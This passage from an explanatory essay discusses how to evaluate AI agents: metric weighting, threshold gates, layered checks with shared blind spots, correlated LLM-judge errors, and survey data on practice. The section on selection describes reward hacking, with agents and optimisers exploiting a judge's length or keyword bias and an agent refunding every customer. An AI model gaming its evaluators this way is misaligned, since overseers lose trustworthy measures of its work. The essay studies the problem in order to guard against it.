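Both models reached the cap on the other three. With equal weights, Llama wins by 2.59 to 2.45. Ali and colleagues report that Gemini wins by 2.62 to 2.37 when unsupported sentences get a weight of 0.30, citations 0.25 and the other four metrics 0.15 each. But those weights add up to 1.15 and produce a near tie at about 2.75. Cutting the four weights of 0.15 to 0.1125 each brings the total to 1, and Gemini then wins by 2.38 to 2.31.

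The ranking therefore depends on whether the bank worries more about unsupported sentences or missed policy breaches. It also depends on the cap, because without it Gemini would win even with equal weights. Ali and colleagues recommend settling these choices in advance, so that nobody can pick weights that favour a preferred model.

The threshold rule favours Llama, which meets every target. Gemini's 80% doesn't exceed the 80% target for policy breaches, so its result is "conditional". But the pilot didn't record sample sizes or confidence intervals, so nobody can say whether Gemini really missed the target. Ali and colleagues advise grading more cases.

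Strict rules also reject good systems, and more often as the number of rules grows. If each of six gates wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the system fails at least one with probability

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

To bring this down to 5%, each gate could wrongly fail a good system only about 0.85% of the time, and achieving that would take many more test cases. Ali and colleagues instead limit the gates to metrics whose failure would cause material harm. The refund shop could set gates for identity checks and refunds to the wrong card, and compare versions on everything else by its cost to the shop.

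### The Swiss cheese argument

Anthropic compares evaluation methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each method is a slice with holes, and a fault that slips through one slice should hit the next. If three checks each miss 20% of faults independently, only 0.8% of faults (0.2³) get past all three.

Now suppose that all three checks use the same judge model, which can't detect 10% of faults. If each check also misses one in nine of the remaining faults, it still misses 20% overall. But together the checks miss at least the 10% that the model can't detect, more than twelve times the 0.8% that the shop expected.

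Different models can share blind spots too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. With independent errors, this would have happened less than once. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

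k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The exact figure may not apply to agent runs, which are a very different task.

Checks from different layers are more likely to fail in different ways, but they can all miss the same error. In the kettle case, a shop with a database check, coded rules and a step-checking judge like Mohammadi's could still have missed the false promise.

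The shop can measure the overlap by planting faults of each kind and counting how many get past every check. It should also count false alarms. If three checks each wrongly flag 5% of good runs and their errors are independent, about 14% of good runs will get at least one false alarm.

### When agents are selected on a score

A score can become less reliable once a team uses it to choose or train agents, partly because of luck. If the shop tests ten versions that all succeed in 80% of cases, each on its own random sample of 200 cases, the highest score will average about 84%. Retesting the top-scoring version on fresh cases corrects this.

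Bias is harder to remove. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In that model, training can raise the score by increasing the bias. For example, if the judge gives longer answers higher scores, training can make answers longer. New cases don't help, because the judge scores longer answers higher there too.

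This can happen at any layer:

- *Component.* A team that selects a policy search on recall alone may end up with one that returns half the policy. Training on the final result has the opposite risk of role drift.
- *Step.* *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained partly on scores for individual turns. After the thirtieth update, those scores kept rising while the results got worse. Phasing out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage.
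- *Trajectory.* In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser found that a judge rewarded certain keywords, and added them to every explanation. The score rose but the explanations didn't improve.
- *Outcome.* If every test customer qualifies for a refund, the highest-scoring agent may be one that refunds everybody. Anthropic had to balance its own tests of web search for a similar reason.
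- *Business impact.* An agent selected on its resolution rate may make it harder for customers to reach an employee.

One safeguard is to keep some checks out of training. The shop could train its agent on outcomes and use the trajectory checks only for testing. But each time the shop rejects a version because of those checks, it slightly favors agents that pass them, so the checks need new cases from time to time.

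### Which layer for which decision

The right layer depends on what the team has to decide.

| Decision | Main evidence | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a fault | Trajectory, to find where the run went wrong | Step and component tests, to isolate the cause and confirm the repair |
| Release a new version | Outcomes over repeated runs, with a few trajectory rules as gates | An A/B test, unless outcome scores have reliably predicted customer results |
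| Buy an agent | Outcomes and acceptance on a sample of the buyer's own past cases | Whether the supplier provides full logs |
| Expand an agent's use | Business impact, measured against a comparison group | Consistency across repeated runs and the share of errors that reviewers catch |

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of what teams do in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams in 2025. Of the 306 practitioners, 86 had an agent in production or a pilot, and 31 of those answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these 31, 74% used human review, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used coded rules, with more than one answer allowed. With so few answers, the true share using human review could be from about 57% to 86%.

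These answers identify the graders but not the layers they graded, so they don't show whether the reviewers read whole trajectories or only final replies. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on methods such as A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. They therefore lacked the repeatable pre-release outcome tests recommended in the table. Some had good reasons for not having test cases, which can take months to collect and label in regulated fields. One supplier's agents also differed too much between clients to share a benchmark.

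Many teams also lack the evidence they need to make decisions about expansion. Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said there was no meaningful baseline. Without a comparison, a team can't estimate what the agent changed.

Practice was otherwise close to what the research recommends. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. Some had experts review the judge's low-confidence cases and a random sample of its high-confidence ones, which gave them a chance to catch high-confidence mistakes.
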